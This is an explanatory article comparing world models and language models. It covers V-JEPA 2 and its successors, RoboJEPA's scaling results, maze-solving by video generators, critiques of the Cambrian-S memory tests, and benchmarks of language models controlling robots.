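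Li complains that people use "world model" for three different things. Suppose a cup is sliding off a table. A renderer produces convincing pictures of the fall, a simulator computes where the cup is and where it will land, and a planner determines how a robot's hand should move to catch it. Li warns that a renderer can produce a flawless aerial shot of a city that becomes incoherent as soon as the camera moves down into the streets. Li sees simulation as the neglected link between pictures and actions.

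LeCun and Li disagree about what to build. Fung argues that a model should predict only what matters for cause and effect instead of generating pixels, and that this makes it smaller, faster and more robust. Li's company, World Labs, does generate pixels. Its *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that produces images, video and three-dimensional scenes. The model was trained from scratch on all of these and on text, so Li's alternative still learns partly from language.

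AMI Labs and World Labs both have a commercial interest in the claim that language models have reached a limit. AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and World Labs plans to use Atlas in Marble, its product for creating 3D environments.

### Learning by filling in missing video

V-JEPA 2 comes from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist until late 2025. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. Training repeats four steps:

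1. Software cuts a video clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and removes some of them.
2. An encoder turns the remaining blocks into lists of numbers.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these lists and the positions of the missing blocks. It predicts the lists that belong there.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the complete clip, and its lists for the missing blocks serve as the right answers.

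Training reduces the difference

‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the complete clip, m gives the missing positions, E is the encoder, Ē its slow copy and P the predictor. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers.

A predictor can predict where a ball rolling across a lawn will be, but not the position of every blade of grass. A model that predicts pixels is still penalized for getting the grass wrong. V-JEPA 2's encoder can leave such details out because the prediction target is the encoder's own description of the scene. But the encoder could then give the same numbers for every clip, which would make its output trivial to predict but useless. Using the slow copy's output as a fixed target prevents this in practice.

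To see what the encoder had learned, Assran and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on several encoders:

| Encoder | Learned mainly from | Something-Something v2 (hand movements) | Diving-48 (types of dive) | ImageNet (objects in photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Video without captions | 75.3% | 90.1% | 84.6% |
| SigLIP2 | Images with captions | 49.9% | 75.3% | 88.0% |
| DINOv2 | Images without captions | 50.7% | 82.5% | 86.1% |

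V-JEPA 2 is much better than encoders trained on captioned images at recognizing movement, and slightly worse at naming objects. This is good evidence that models learn something from video that they don't learn from captioned images, although the encoders' training data also differed in other ways, and V-JEPA 2's included unlabelled clips from Something-Something v2.

### Planning with predicted results

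Watching video doesn't show a model what its own actions will do. Assran and colleagues therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The predictor takes the current frame and an action, and predicts the encoder's description of the next frame. Each action is seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

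To make the arm pick up a cup, a person supplies a photograph of the gripper holding the cup. The system then looks for the action a that minimises

‖P(a, s, z) − g‖₁

where s is the state of the gripper, z describes the current picture and g describes the photograph. It tries 800 random actions in its predictions, keeps those that come closest to the goal, samples new ones around them, and does this ten times. The robot makes the chosen move, takes a new picture and plans again.

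Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learned by copying demonstrations. Each figure covers 20 attempts:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
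| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action, while Cosmos took four minutes and considered only a tenth as many candidates, so V-JEPA 2 evaluated each candidate about 150 times faster. Cosmos also never managed to pick up an object and place it. These results support LeCun's case for predicting without generating pixels, at least for planning, although Cosmos's developers hadn't built it for this and Assran and colleagues had to adapt it.

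The robot needed a lot of help. To pick up and place objects, it was given two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, and the researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. Prediction errors also build up over long sequences. The predictor gives only one future, though a dropped cup could roll either way. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a variant that can represent several futures, but the variant's developers have only analyzed it in theory and tried it on toy problems.

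### The successors to V-JEPA 2

After training on a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 still recorded fine spatial detail poorly. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's patch descriptions were noisy and that a simple probe could not estimate depth from them well. The paper traced this to the training objective, which scored only the missing blocks and so didn't reward the encoder for describing each visible block accurately. Scoring the visible blocks too cut the typical depth error from 0.68 to 0.47 metres. This initially made the model worse at recognising movement, but also training its intermediate layers recovered nearly all of the lost performance. A larger model, more images and higher resolution reduced the depth error to 0.31 metres.

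V-JEPA 2 therefore had a spatial weakness even though it had learned from video, and its developers fixed the weakness by changing the training method. Learning from video doesn't guarantee a good grasp of layout, and models that learn from captions can also have one.

The better descriptions raised the success rate for grasping a cup from six in ten to eight in ten, partly because the new model could plan eight steps ahead. The rate for picking up and placing stayed at eight in ten. Most remaining failures came from opening or closing the gripper at the wrong moment.

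The latest successor for robots is RoboJEPA, from October 2026. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error followed

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the computation used in training, E is again the floor that scaling can't lower, and the other letters are constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two larger ones.

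In simulation, skills appeared in a consistent order as training compute increased. Moving the arm to a position took about 10²⁰ operations, and carrying an object took about 3 × 10²⁰. Getting round an obstacle began to work at about 10²¹, and no model could push an object to a target until about 10²². World models therefore also improve with scale, and some of their spatial skills appear only in large models. But the fitted curves suggest that the models are close to the floor E with their current data and training. Training on longer predictions lowered that floor, so here too the training method mattered as well as the size.

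On a real arm, Zholus and colleagues compared RoboJEPA with two models that take written instructions and output movements:

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick up and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Photograph | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

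RoboJEPA's 27% doesn't mean it is worse than V-JEPA 2, because it was given only a photograph of the final result and no intermediate ones. The text-guided models may have failed at lifting because the word "lift" was rare in their robot training, which would be a problem with instructions. The table is therefore weak evidence about which kind of model understands space better.

### Solving mazes by generating video

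A video generator could solve a spatial puzzle by showing the solution. Given a picture of a maze, it produces a clip in which a dot moves along the corridors to the exit, with each frame continuing from the last.

Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, call this a chain of frames. Google's Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Counting the best of ten is generous, however. If every maze were equally hard and each attempt succeeded with probability p, then

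1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.78

gives p = 0.14, or about one success in seven attempts.

Veo may also use a language model to rewrite the request, so the language model might have solved the maze instead of the video generator. But Wiedemer and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve such mazes from the picture alone, so the video generator probably solved it. In Wen's 2026 experiments with written problems, however, the generators succeeded only when something else had supplied the answer. The two results are compatible if generators can follow a corridor but can't do arithmetic. A maze is also flat, so solving one doesn't answer Li's complaint that generated cities fall apart when the camera enters them.

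### Cambrian-S and memory for long videos

*Cambrian-S*, a paper from November 2025 whose authors include LeCun and Li, argues that models need to keep track of space through long videos. Its model predicts its own description of the next frame and treats a large error as a surprise worth remembering. In one test, the model must list, in order, the places where an out-of-place object appeared. In another, it must count the objects of one kind in a video that passes through several rooms.

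*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (Udandarao et al., 2025) showed that the memory test doesn't require spatial memory. The paper's method keeps only the few frames that best match the object's name and compares them with the answer options. It has no record of the rooms' layout, but it scored about 95% even on four-hour videos.

They also repeated the videos in the counting test up to five times. The number of different objects stayed the same, yet Cambrian-S's score fell from 42% to 0%, which suggests that it counts the same objects again when a room reappears. This fits *ReVSI*'s finding that the model nearly always counted objects that were no longer in the video. Predicting the next frame had not given it a lasting representation of the space.

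WalkerBench is harder to pass this way, because the model has to find its own route through a city from first-person pictures, without GPS or street names. According to 雷峰网's *从三维视觉到世界模型*, a Chinese conference report, vision-language models judge short stretches well but lose their sense of direction on long walks. The test's developers added software that records each place, its coordinates and the direction of travel on a map, and that separates route planning from interpreting the pictures. The average score of nine models roughly doubled, with no new training on video. Much of the difficulty was therefore in keeping track of position and direction, which a written map can help with.

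### Language models in charge of robots

If language models lacked any useful model of the physical world, they should control robots poorly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests this with AA-Robotics-Sim, in which a language model controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, watering plants and loading a dishwasher.

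Each model gets five practice attempts per task, then ten scored attempts in new rooms. It may carry over only the notes, code and reusable skills it wrote during practice for operating the robot, and its weights don't change. All the headline scores come after practice, so they don't show how much practice contributed.

| Model | Score out of 100, with partial credit | Full successes in 100 attempts |
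|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at the piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

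The piano and the abacus mostly require working out what to do and then moving precisely to known places. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that general models can handle tasks that consist mainly of planning. Laundry is different because cloth changes shape when the robot touches it, so a plan made from one picture quickly goes out of date. LeCun and Li would expect a model that learned from text to fail at this kind of task.

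Results from real robots suggest that the weakness is shrinking. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models control two arms on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at unfolding the T-shirt.

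Outsiders can't tell whether these gains came from learning about action, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training data. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI robotics employee getting Astra to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. OpenAI is clearly interested in robots, so Astra may have been trained on recordings of them.

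The software between the model and the robot can also supply part of the skill. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that older models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed in tests without ready-made commands, though automatic debugging and a growing library of functions made up for much of the shortfall. HomeBody, a system from Caltech and Stanford, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control a real humanoid robot, and gives the model a stored record of the room and a library of movements. In a demonstration where the robot fetched medicine from a drawer that was out of view at the start, Astra decided what to do but didn't have to work out how to keep the robot balanced.

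Robots with specialised training do better at some household work. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of 15 challenges within months, though their designer had expected them to take years. Models of this kind usually start from a vision-language model and then learn from recorded robot movements. Their success shows that action data is valuable for skilled handling, but also that developers can add it to the existing approach without starting again.

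### Has a world model beaten the best vision-language models?

The closest thing to a shared test is IntPhys 2, Meta's test of intuitive physics. Fung says people are nearly perfect at it, general models score at most 55.6% (guessing would give 50%), and JEPA models fall in between. For the other four tests in that part of her talk, she compares people only with general models. On PhysBench, for example, people score 95.9% and the best general model scores less than 52%. These gaps don't show that a world model would do better, and the general models she names include GPT-4o, which is more than two years old.

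Assran and colleagues also connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model. The combined system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about video, setting a 2025 record for models with about 8 billion parameters. This shows that an encoder trained without captions can still support good answers in words. But the combined system is itself a vision-language model, and its record was only among small models.

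World Labs reports that Atlas beats specialised systems at reconstructing scenes in three dimensions, but this doesn't show how it compares with GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. RoboJEPA and GPT-6.2 Astra have both controlled real robot arms, but with different tasks and equipment, so RoboJEPA's 50% at lifting an object and Astra's 41.2% across 16 tasks don't show which model is better.
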